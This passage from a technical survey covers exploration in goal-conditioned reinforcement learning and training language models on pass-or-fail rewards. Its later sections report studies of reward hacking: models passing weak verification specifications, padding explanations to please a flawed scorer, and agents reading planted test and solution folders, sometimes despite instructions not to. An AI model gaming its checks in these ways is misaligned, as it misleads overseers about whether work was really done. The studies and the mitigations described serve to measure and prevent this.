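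*DISCOVER* requires little from the designer beyond the target and a success test that works for any goal. Replacing the estimated distance to the target with the straight-line distance made the agent explore only marginally faster. The drawback is the extra computation needed to train several value networks instead of one.

### Two methods from 2026

Two later methods also choose practice goals from visited states, but use different criteria. SIERL, from Sotirchos and colleagues, scores a state's familiarity by multiplying N/(N + 1) over the states on the way to it, where N is the number of times the agent has visited each one. With ten such states, the score is 0.35 if the agent has visited each 9 times and 0.90 if it has visited each 99 times. SIERL discards the most familiar states. Among the rest, it favours states with a low estimated cost from the start and on to the target, and states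 the agent has already practised somewhat. Once the agent reaches the practice goal, it heads for the real one.

*Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) introduces DCP, a method that guides exploration without counts. DCP builds on contrastive learning, explained below, in which a network turns each state into a vector. Every 25 steps, DCP compares 32 visited states with the goal and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the goal's. The policy then receives the direction and distance to that state in the vector space, rather than the state itself. After training, the policy receives the direction to the real goal instead.

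Sotirchos and colleagues tested SIERL on small grid worlds, with ten runs for each method. In three hallways where the agent had to repeat an exact move several times, SIERL reached the main goal about as reliably as a novelty bonus. In a grid of four rooms, the novelty bonus did better. SIERL had a clearer advantage in reaching other, randomly chosen goals, which the novelty bonus did not teach the agent to reach. These results give a designer who cares about only one goal little reason to prefer SIERL, although it does leave the reward unchanged.

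Swaminathan and colleagues tested DCP on nine simulated robot tasks against ordinary contrastive learning, with five runs each. DCP had the higher average success rate on seven tasks, was about equal on one and lost on one. In a separate test with three runs per task, these were the percentages of attempts that reached the goal within 1,000 steps:

| Task | DCP | Ordinary contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|
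| Arm pushes a cylinder, easy version | 44.8 | 1.0 |
| Arm pushes a cylinder, hard version | 52.1 | 19.8 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| Four-legged robot in the hardest maze | 15.6 | 19.8 |
| Four-legged robot moves a ball to a target | 11.5 | 24.0 |

The method fails on the ball task because the robot rarely touches the ball early in training. Few of the states it visits have the ball in a new place, so the direction DCP computes depends mostly on the robot's position. Relabelling fails for the same reason when a gripper never touches the box.

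The two methods have not been tested on the same task. SIERL relies on visit counts, which limits it to discrete states, so DCP is the more plausible choice for robots. However, Swaminathan and colleagues compared DCP with only one outside method, contrastive learning.

### Contrastive learning from a single example of the goal

*Contrastive learning* trains a network to tell pairs that belong together from pairs that don't. When the method is used to learn to reach goals, each pair consists of a state and action, and a later state. The network learns to score how likely that later state is to follow the action. In an actor-critic method such as this one, this network is the *critic*.

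The critic turns the current state s and action a into a vector φ(s, a) and a possible later state s′ into a vector ψ(s′). Its score is the inner product φ(s, a)·ψ(s′), which is large when the two vectors point the same way.

For each training example, the method takes a state and action from a recorded episode and looks ahead a random number of steps. It stops at each step with probability 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 it looks 100 steps ahead on average. The state it finds there, s₁, is the right answer. Later states from other examples, s₂ to s_N, are the wrong ones. Training raises

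log [exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(s₁)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(sⱼ))],

where the sum covers all N candidates. The fraction is the probability that the critic gives to the right answer. With 256 candidates, an untrained critic gives it about 1 in 256. Liu and colleagues add a small penalty that keeps the scores from growing too large.

A perfectly trained critic has the score

φ(s, a)·ψ(s′) = log [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′)],

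where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of finding s′ when looking ahead from s and a, and p(s′) is its probability over all the recorded data. Suppose the goal makes up one in 1,000 later states overall, but one in 50 after a push to the left and one in 200 after a push to the right. The scores are log 20, or about 3.0, and log 5, or about 1.6, so the policy should push left. The term p(s′) is the same for both actions and does not affect the choice.

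This training needs no reward because the agent only has to know which states came later in each episode, and the recording shows this. The policy chooses an action with a high score φ(s, a)·ψ(g) for the goal g. When states are discrete, this amounts to maximising the reward of 1 for every step at the goal.

In earlier work on contrastive learning, the designer had to provide a range of practice goals. Liu and colleagues gave the agent one example of the finished task and had it pursue that goal in every episode. The agent still trained its policy on many goals taken from its recorded experience, but it collected all its data while trying to reach the single goal it was given. The designer has to specify a complete successful state, but doesn't need to provide a tolerance, distance measure or demonstration.

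They used three tasks with a simulated robot arm and a spiral maze. First they measured how often random actions would succeed, then they trained five agents on each task:

| Task | Random episodes without a success | First success, average trial |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
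| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

Each arm test used 75 million random steps. Random behaviour never succeeded in 600,000 episodes, so its true success rate is very probably below one in 200,000. Chance therefore can't explain a first success after 3,197 or even 15,895 trials.

The agents learned useful skills before they first succeeded. They learned to move the gripper, then to nudge and slide the object, and later to pick it up. Some of their behavior had no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. In their final policies, one agent pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it out, while another lifted it and dropped it gently into place.

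Liu and colleagues also trained the same algorithm with easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. Training with only the single hard goal gave considerably higher success rates on all four tasks. Soft Actor-Critic rarely reached the goal, whether it had a 0-or-1 reward, relabelling or a dense reward made for the task. With the dense reward, its return still kept rising during training.

In this comparison, within this amount of training, one algorithm with an example of the goal did better than another with a hand-made measure of progress. Dense rewards can still solve the arm tasks, as earlier work had shown. The algorithm matters a great deal, because the other methods gained little from a single goal.

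### Why the agent explores

The success was surprising because the method does not seem to reward exploration. Until the agent reaches the goal, the recorded later states don't include it, so the critic's score for it is a guess. Liu and colleagues had expected such guesses to be useless for training a policy.

Training the policy on a single goal alone made performance worse, which ruled out the explanation that the agent succeeded by specialising in that goal. Exploration also failed when one network that took the state, action and goal together replaced the two vectors. This suggested that the vectors were important but did not show how they worked.

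Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, proposed an explanation. They define a state's resemblance to the goal as ψ(s)·ψ(g), the inner product of its vector with the goal's. Their first theorem assumes that training makes the vector for an action equal to the average vector of the states that follow it:

φ(s, a) = E[ψ(s′)].

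Taking the inner product of both sides with ψ(g) gives

φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = E[ψ(s′)·ψ(g)].

The left side is the score that the policy maximises, and the right side is the average resemblance of later states to the goal. The agent therefore behaves as if it earned a reward in every state for how closely that state resembles the goal, even if it has never seen the goal.

Suppose an agent can stay near a room it knows well, with a resemblance of 0.1, or head for an unexplored corridor, with a resemblance of 0.8. After one action, 70 per cent of later states are in the room and 30 per cent are in the corridor, which gives a score of 0.31. After another, 20 per cent are in the room and 80 per cent are in the corridor, which gives a score of 0.66, so the agent takes the second action and heads for the corridor.

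The agent would get stuck there if the corridor kept its high resemblance to the goal. The second theorem explains why the resemblance falls. At the start of training, the network gives nearly the same vector to every state, including the goal, so all states resemble the goal. As the agent visits states, the critic has to learn which of them follow which actions. A component shared by all the vectors adds the same amount to every candidate's score and cancels out of the fraction above, so it can't help the critic pick the right answer. Because the vectors have a fixed length, training replaces the shared component with differences that do help. States on failed routes end up with zero resemblance to the goal, and the agent moves on to places it has not yet ruled out.

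Once the agent reaches the goal, training treats the goal as a right answer for the states on the way there. Those states' vectors move towards the goal's vector, so the agent can follow the same path again. Bastankhah and colleagues observed this in their experiments but did not prove that it always happens.

### How far the theorems reach

At the end of training, the assumption behind the first theorem holds exactly if the recorded routes share no states. It holds up to a constant factor if the vectors have many dimensions and are spread evenly over a sphere. Real routes usually cross, and the vectors may not be spread perfectly evenly, so the theorem describes a real agent only approximately.

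The second theorem requires more assumptions. It assumes that the goal is absent from the data and that the goal's vector stays fixed, while all the other vectors begin with the same share of the goal's vector plus independent random noise. It also assumes that the vectors have many dimensions and a fixed length, the batches are large and the learning rate is small. The fixed length is central to the argument, but Liu and colleagues did not fix the length of their vectors in 2024, so the theorem describes a close variant of the algorithm that solved the arm tasks.

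Experiments make the explanation more convincing than the theorems alone would. Bastankhah and colleagues built a small model that used a table with one vector for each state instead of a neural network, and in which the agent knew the result of every action. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the first success, the states the agent visited most came to resemble the goal least, but afterward the most visited states resembled it most.

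When the vectors were replaced with a table that held a separate score for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. This kind of exploration therefore doesn't require neural networks, but it does seem to require vectors that force states to share information. Networks can still help, because a fall in resemblance at one state spreads to its neighbours, so the agent doesn't have to rule out states one by one.

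Like the agent that starts with high values for untried actions, the table-based agent expects the best from places it has not visited. This similarity suggests that the contrastive agent may have to search the whole space in the worst case. Nobody has yet proved a limit on how much experience it needs.

The account also explains why a range of human-chosen goals did worse. In a maze of four rooms, an agent that pursued randomly chosen goals did not push frequently visited states far enough from the target's vector, so those states still attracted the agent. An agent that always pursues the target keeps testing the places that most resemble it. But when Liu and colleagues gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, it headed towards the goal, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored.

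### Steering the agent away from danger

If resemblance to the goal attracts the agent, a designer can change its route by changing the vectors. Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch in one of the four rooms the same vector as the goal. The agent visited that room far more often, and it frequently detoured through the patch even when it reached the real goal.

They then made a safety-aware version by setting

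ψ(s) = −ψ(g)

for every state in one room. This gives the room the lowest possible resemblance. The agent avoided the room both during training and afterwards, and found another way to the goal. A penalty in the reward usually teaches an agent to avoid a place only after it has been there, so avoiding the room during training is a real advantage.

The designer has to know which states are dangerous before training starts, so the method again requires some of the knowledge that a single goal example had made unnecessary. An unmarked trap would attract the agent like any other unexplored place. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the method does not guarantee that the agent will never enter a marked region.

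### Planning with the same vectors

In October 2026, Park and colleagues used contrastive vectors to plan intermediate goals as well as to choose actions. Their method, C-Slerp, scales every vector to length 1, so all the states lie on a sphere. It places waypoints at equal intervals along the shortest arc from the current state to the goal. If the two vectors are 90 degrees apart and the plan has two waypoints, the waypoints lie at 30 and 60 degrees. A learned rotation adjusts the arc, because getting from one state to another may be harder than getting back.

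The method sets the number of waypoints by finding how many typical jumps into the future best connect the current state to the goal. It then gives the policy the furthest waypoint that is within reach according to the critic, and replans at regular intervals. As a tower nears completion, the plans need fewer waypoints.

Without rewards or demonstrations, C-Slerp learned to build towers of up to eight cubes when the agent could apply forces directly to the cubes, and up to five when it had to use a gripper. None of the five other goal-reaching methods succeeded on all the gripper tasks, and most never succeeded on any. C-Slerp made little progress on the eight-cube tower when the number of waypoints was fixed, so it needed the flexible plan for that task.

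The tower experiments drew goals from a range, but Park and colleagues also ran the harder test with a single fixed goal. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach the furthest point of each of two mazes. C-Slerp had the highest success rate in both. Ordinary contrastive learning and one method that plans over a graph of landmarks had some success, and the other three had none.

A designer who can give one complete example of success and run a very large number of simulated attempts can now train an agent to reach goals that random behaviour would almost never find. Needing so many attempts is still a serious obstacle for real robots, because each one takes time and may cause damage. Park and colleagues have tested C-Slerp only in simulation, where they gave the agent exact information about its state rather than camera images.

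## Language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards

Developers now use the same kind of reward to train language models that reason, write code and operate computers. The model attempts a problem, then a program compares its final answer with the correct one or runs a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call this a *verifiable reward*.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes how text generation fits the usual reinforcement learning framework. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the transition adds that token to the text. The designer therefore knows exactly how this environment responds, but often doesn't know how to solve the problem or how to score a half-finished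 attempt. When the model works in a terminal or a browser, the environment also includes software whose behaviour is much harder to predict.

### Programs in place of learned judges

An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a learned reward. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network learns a score r for each answer. The usual model gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

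1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores 2 points more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Because the score is only an estimate, the language model may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of giving better answers. To limit this, training usually penalises the language model for moving too far from the original model, but the penalty also limits how much it can learn.

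The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, used rule-based rewards instead. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) cites their reason, which is that checking against true answers avoids the risk of over-optimising a learned reward model. Over-optimisation means the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. Robots trained on vision-language models' judgements had the same problem.

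If the answer to a problem is 117, a model that answers 116 fails, no matter how it words its response. But a pass-or-fail reward depends only on the answer, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound argument. This kind of reward also works only for tasks whose results a program can check.

### Learning from a group of answers

Many developers train on these rewards with group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the method that Xu and colleagues used to train robot arms. For each prompt, the model writes K answers, and the program gives each one a reward r_i of 0 or 1. The *advantage* of answer i is

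A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. In practice, the formula's denominator includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Kazakov and Javat note that GRPO needs half as much memory as PPO because it doesn't train a second network to predict the reward.

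These are the advantages in a group of eight:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect. As noted earlier, a group in which every answer fails has none, and the same is true if every answer passes. If each answer passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group contains both results is

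1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) uses this formula to explain why the effective size of a training set can be much smaller than its number of prompts.

| Success rate p | Useful groups, K = 8 | Useful groups, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.47 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.006 |

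Larger groups are more often useful, but the model has to write more answers for each one. When p is small, the chance that a group is useful is roughly Kp, so the model has to write about 1/p answers for each useful group, whatever the group size. At p = 0.0001, that is about 10,000 answers. The formula is also symmetric between success and failure, so a prompt that the model gets right 99 per cent of the time is as uninformative as one it gets right 1 per cent of the time. The information per episode, calculated earlier, has the same symmetry.

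A learner with a *critic*, a network that predicts the reward, doesn't need groups because it compares each attempt's reward with the critic's prediction. It can learn from even a single failure if the critic predicted a success. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tried both approaches on long tasks in a Linux terminal. With GRPO, the model solved 51.7 per cent of the test tasks after both 10 and 20 training steps. With PPO and a critic, it solved between 55 and 57 per cent over the same period and later improved further.

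They give several reasons for the difference. On hard tasks, every attempt in a group often fails. Repeating each task K times leaves room for fewer different tasks in each training step, and a group isn't complete until its slowest attempt ends. The GRPO run had only two evaluations, so it can't show what longer training would have done.

### The hit rate that pretraining supplies

A language model that chose tokens at random would almost never get a reward. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular sentence of 14 tokens would be about one in 10^72. Pretraining on large amounts of text makes the reward usable, because the model already produces some correct answers before reinforcement learning begins.

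Clay and colleagues tested how much this initial hit rate matters. They rewarded models only for producing one film quotation of fourteen words, with a length penalty to discourage rambling. They also prepared a version of each model that had practised the quotation beforehand, and another that they had trained to avoid it. These are the percentages of outputs that contained the quotation:

| Model | Original: before → after | Practised version: before → after |
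|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 → 0.00 | 42.8 → 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 → 99.9 | 28.8 → 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 → 10.0 | 14.0 → 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 → 0.71 | 7.96 → 92.5 |

All the models that had learned to avoid the quotation stayed at zero. The largest model also failed in its original form, while the slightly smaller Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps and then succeeded. Initial hit rate therefore mattered more than size here. In groups of eight attempts, about a quarter of the groups would contain a success, and so be useful for training, at a hit rate of 3.52 per cent, compared with about one in forty at 0.31 per cent.

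Kazakov and Javat trained three base models of the same size in the same way on a set of hard, real mathematics problems. The best version of Qwen 3 reached 84.0 per cent accuracy, while the best versions of Llama 3.1 and Apertus reached 3.9 and 3.5 per cent. Qwen 3 was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens and the other two on about 15 trillion. The models also differ in design and in the kinds of text they were trained on, so Kazakov and Javat present the effect of pretraining as a hypothesis.

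A capable base model can still fail if training is unstable. In the same study, Qwen 3 reached 73.1 per cent accuracy when the researchers trained it through small added matrices. When they doubled the size of the matrices and kept the same reward, accuracy fell to 4.7 per cent. Neither larger batches nor larger groups prevented this kind of collapse.

Because of its pretraining, a model can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to whether its answers are correct. Clay and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model on 100 problems, giving each answer a random reward between 0 and 1, and its accuracy on mathematics tests rose. They suggest that the answers a model gives most often get more reinforcement by chance, which helps if those answers are already right. When trained with random rewards, OLMo 3, a model without the same strength in mathematics, fell from 86 to about 32 per cent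 on a test of school mathematics. A higher test score is therefore not enough to show that a model learned from the success test, and a run with random rewards is a useful comparison.

### Paying for partial success

If the model almost never passes, a designer can give it partial credit. Clay and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on one problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition: how many pairs of whole numbers x and y, each between −100 and 100, satisfy

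12x² − xy − 6y² = 0?

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

The sparse reward was 1 for the answer 117 and 0 for anything else. For the dense reward, a language model checked each attempt for five intermediate results and gave increasing credit for them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this problem and then sampled 128 answers:

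| Training | Original model | Practised version | Version trained to avoid the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 10.2% | 85.9% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 92.2% | 86.7% | 0% |

With the dense reward, the original model combined partial steps into complete solutions that differed from the one the practised version had seen. The version trained to avoid the answer never recovered it, but its average dense reward rose to about 0.6, so it relearned some of the steps. Clay and colleagues present this as evidence against a common view that reinforcement learning can only make a model's existing abilities more reliable.

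The comparison is well controlled, but the researchers trained and tested on the same single problem. They also had to know the solution in order to list its steps. Doing that for every problem takes much more knowledge than a pass-or-fail reward requires. The initial hit rate does not fully explain why the sparse reward failed, because at 3.9 per cent it was slightly higher than the rate from which Qwen2-7B learned the film quotation almost perfectly.

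Yang and colleagues used partial credit on a much larger scale, with a model of 122 billion parameters. Each of their 15,000 training tasks gives the model a computer to work on, for example to find and repair a fault in a program, and includes a set of automatic checks. If an attempt passes P checks, its reward is

r = P / 20.

The reward depends on the number of checks passed rather than the share, because harder tasks have more checks. Passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. The tasks have a median of 4 checks and a maximum of about 35, so some attempts can earn more than 1. This reward is denser than a pass-or-fail reward because it distinguishes degrees of success, but it still arrives only at the end of the attempt, so the critic has to estimate how much each action contributed.

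The researchers first trained the model on examples of good behaviour, which brought its score to 49.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 test tasks. Reinforcement learning with partial credit then raised the score to 64.0 per cent. The model still had to pass all of a test task's checks to solve it, so it had also become better at completing whole tasks.

An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward improved only from 43.8 to 47.2 per cent. That run started from the base model, used different training tasks and began with an untrained critic whose predictions were worse than useless for about half the run. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these differences prevent a direct comparison of the rewards. Their result shows that partial credit can work well in a large system, but Clay and colleagues provide better evidence that it can succeed where a pass-or-fail reward fails.

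*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also used partial credit, to train agents that operate ordinary software through screenshots. A program divides each task into smaller criteria and gives a score between 0 and 1. On a standard test, one model improved from 54.5 to 62.1 per cent and another from 62.2 to 72.6 per cent. Both models had also trained on a stronger model's successful attempts before reinforcement learning, so the reward accounts for only part of the gain.

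### What the extra terms encourage

Partial credit can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a task has ten checks. One approach always passes nine of them, and another passes all ten half the time and four the rest of the time. If the reward is P/20, where P is the number of checks passed, the first approach averages 0.45 and the second 0.35. Under a pass-or-fail reward, they average 0 and 0.5. Rewarding each check is not potential-based shaping, which would prevent such reversals, so the designer has to decide whether passing nine checks out of ten is worth anything.

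The film quotation is an example from training. Clay and colleagues tried a dense reward based on edit distance, the number of letters the model would have to add, remove or replace to get the quotation exactly right. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's final success rate from 10 to nearly 50 per cent. But the version that had practised the quotation did worse with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because a near miss already earned almost full reward.

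In experiments with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues found that rewarding each check passed could encourage longer attempts, as the agent kept working to pass more checks. A penalty on length did not solve this. One version of the penalty led to attempts of more than 50 turns, where a turn is one exchange with the terminal. They trained the large model without a penalty and monitored the length of its attempts, which doubled from about 10 to 21 turns and then levelled off. On the test tasks, however, the final model averaged 94 turns, compared with 32 before reinforcement learning.

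The training system also limited which attempts could earn partial credit. To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, it started more than it needed and cancelled those still running when the batch was full. In one step, it cancelled 48 of 561 attempts. Partial credit should help long attempts at hard tasks most, but these are also the most likely to be cancelled.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training models on one or a few processors, recommends training first on worked examples, then adding partial credit if the reward stays at zero. If the model learns to exploit the partial credit, the book recommends making it depend on a correct answer. For example, if a bonus of 0.2 for good use of a search tool counts only when the answer is right, a wrong answer with perfect searches earns 0 instead of 0.2. This removes the exploit,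 but in its strictest form it also stops partial credit from helping a model that never answers correctly, so it is more useful once the model succeeds fairly often.

### Better specifications and a sparser reward

Tan's study of formal verification shows that improving a success test can make learning harder. The models wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each task comes with a *specification*, which states which inputs are permitted and what must be true of the result. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests check only some inputs.

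Verification is one of the strictest success tests available, but it proves only that a program meets its specification. Tan therefore also checked that the model had not changed the specification or switched off the verifier. A program that passed every check earned a reward of 1, one that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0.

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 tasks with groups of eight and tested it on another 265. The average reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 steps. Because the reward includes partial credit, this average means that between 53 and 58 per cent of the programs passed verification. By step 500 the test reward had fallen to 0.539, although the training reward was still rising.

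Tan then read the programs the model had written for five of the test tasks. Many were very short, and the model often repeated the same pattern. Some specifications were too weak. One required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned zero passed. Others contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. The 0.1 reward for compiling also encouraged programs that compiled but proved nothing. The verifier worked correctly in all these cases. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from such faults, but enough to show that the score couldn't be taken at face value.

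To remove weak tasks, Tan had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks on how well the specification matched the description in words, how much of the solution the specification gave away, and how difficult the task was. 1,149 tasks passed the filter, including 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first experiment.

On the filtered tasks, the same single-attempt training started from an average reward of 0.003, reached 0.247 at step 120 and then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The reward on the training tasks fell too, so the model was not simply memorising them. The useful-group formula helps explain the difference. Before training, at most 16 per cent of groups of eight attempts on the original tasks could have contained both a verified program and a failure, compared with at most 2.4 per cent on the filtered tasks. Tan concludes that filtering made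 the reward more faithful to the intended task but gave the model less to learn from. The filtered tasks also came from more sources and required a different output format, so filtering may not explain the whole drop.

In a third experiment, the model could make up to four attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. A success on attempt t earned a reward of 0.75^(t−1), which falls from 1 on the first attempt to 0.42 on the fourth. The model received a penalty of 0.5 for changing the specification or avoiding verification. The share of test tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent.

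Tan compares this with the 9.7 per cent from the single-attempt run but warns that much else had changed. The new model had 30 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and the reward and training software were different. The first figure is also an average reward that includes partial credit, while the second is a rate of verified solutions.

The model learned little from the error messages about how to repair its programs. Of 90 successful runs that Tan logged on test tasks, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. After a failure, the model often replaced its program with something almost empty. It learned most easily to produce valid output. Formatting errors fell from about 70 per cent of attempts to 1 or 2 per cent, and the share of attempts that compiled rose from about 5 to 67 per cent. The share that passed verification rose only from 1 or 2 per cent to about 10 per cent.

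### Training on rewards with known errors

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting where it is possible to measure exactly how far a success test departs from the real aim, which nobody can do in most tasks. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can score the explanation exactly by finding every smallest set of features that is enough to determine the decision.

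The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the exact score and on several flawed versions, and recorded the exact score throughout. The model started at 0.731. These are the results after 150 steps:

| What the reward measured | True score at the end | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quality of the explanation | 0.871 | Named fewer irrelevant features |
| Whether the named features were enough to determine the decision | 0.667 | Named more and more features |
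| Only whether the decision was right | 0.714 | Learned almost nothing |

Under the second reward, the model's own score rose to 0.940 while its explanations got worse. The reward did not penalize naming irrelevant features, so the model learned to name about eight of the ten. Under the third reward, every answer in a group usually had the right decision and earned 1, so the advantages were zero in 137 of the 150 steps. This is the all-pass case of the useful-group formula, and it occurred even though the explanations could still have improved a lot.

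The errors can also be harmless. Training worked about as well when a language model, rather than an exact program, identified the features. Random errors in identifying the features weakened learning but did not make the trained model name more features. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the direction of an error matters as well as its size. The most dangerous tests are those that too readily give credit for something the model can easily do.

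They recommend checking a reward before training by giving it pairs of good and bad answers and counting how often it scores the worse one higher. The reward that ignored irrelevant features did this in 20.8 per cent of pairs. The check takes little effort, but the designer has to think of the right bad answers to include. In repeated experiments with other models and settings, the same reward caused damage in all ten runs. The damage was statistically clear in seven, but its size varied too much to predict. The models were small and the task was unusual, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how common they are.

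Ordinary software tests can also accept incorrect solutions. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rajan that found this in 28.5 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems.

### How often models exploit their tests

Exploitation is hard to measure because a successful exploit looks like legitimate success. One solution is to plant an opportunity to exploit the environment and record whether the model uses it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this in 21 text games, where a model could find a hidden solution, use a fault in the game's code, or read or change its opponent's instructions. They tested 12 models and counted a run of three games as exploitation if the model used any of these opportunities.

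The average exploit rate was 17.2 per cent, ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5-Codex, had rates of 16.0 and 23.3 per cent. In separate experiments, most models exploited the games more often as the games got harder. Telling them not to reduced the rate but did not bring it to zero. When a model played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, it almost always repeated an exploit it had used once.

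Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder that the agent could open, and software recorded any access. These are the rates for three of the five agents:

| Agent | No instruction | Told to avoid unintended solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% |
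| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% |

When the instruction named the folder and told the agent not to read it, GPT-5.6 Sol never read it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still did in 16.3 per cent of tasks. The general instruction is a more realistic test because a designer usually doesn't know which weakness an agent will find. The agents again exploited harder tasks more often, and half of those that did opened the folder within the first quarter of the attempt.

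The rates without an instruction need careful interpretation. A notice in the folder described its contents but did not forbid reading them, and an agent exploring an unfamiliar computer might open the folder for ordinary reasons. In one case, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. However, the software recorded only the planted opportunities, so the agents may have found others that it missed.

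The rate also depends heavily on the kind of opportunity, so a single figure for how often a model cheats would mean little. The researchers ran four of the agents on two other benchmarks from 2025. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by violating the written instructions, the agents exploited the tests in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks. On EvilGenie, they did so in at most 2 per cent.

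None of these measurements shows that pass-or-fail training caused the behaviour, because the researchers tested finished models and did not compare training methods. The experiments by Tan and by Arunkumar and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because in both, the exploitation developed while the model was learning from the reward.

Developers can remove some opportunities to earn the reward without completing the task before training begins. Wang and colleagues use two AI agents to set up each task. One prepares the starting state of the computer and an example of the finished task. The other writes the reward program from the task description and those two states, without seeing how the first agent produced them. When a single agent did both jobs, its reward program tended to check for the steps it had used itself rather than for the result.

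Yang and colleagues had a language model review their 15,000 tasks for weak tests, leaked answers and requirements missing from the instructions. At first it accepted only 5,902, rejected 5,847 and rated the rest borderline. Many became usable after the researchers rewrote the instructions. But the tests still run on a computer the agent controls, and nothing detects whether it has altered them. The researchers suggest making the test files read-only and checking that they are unchanged before running them. This would protect the tests from tampering, but weak tests would still accept wrong solutions.
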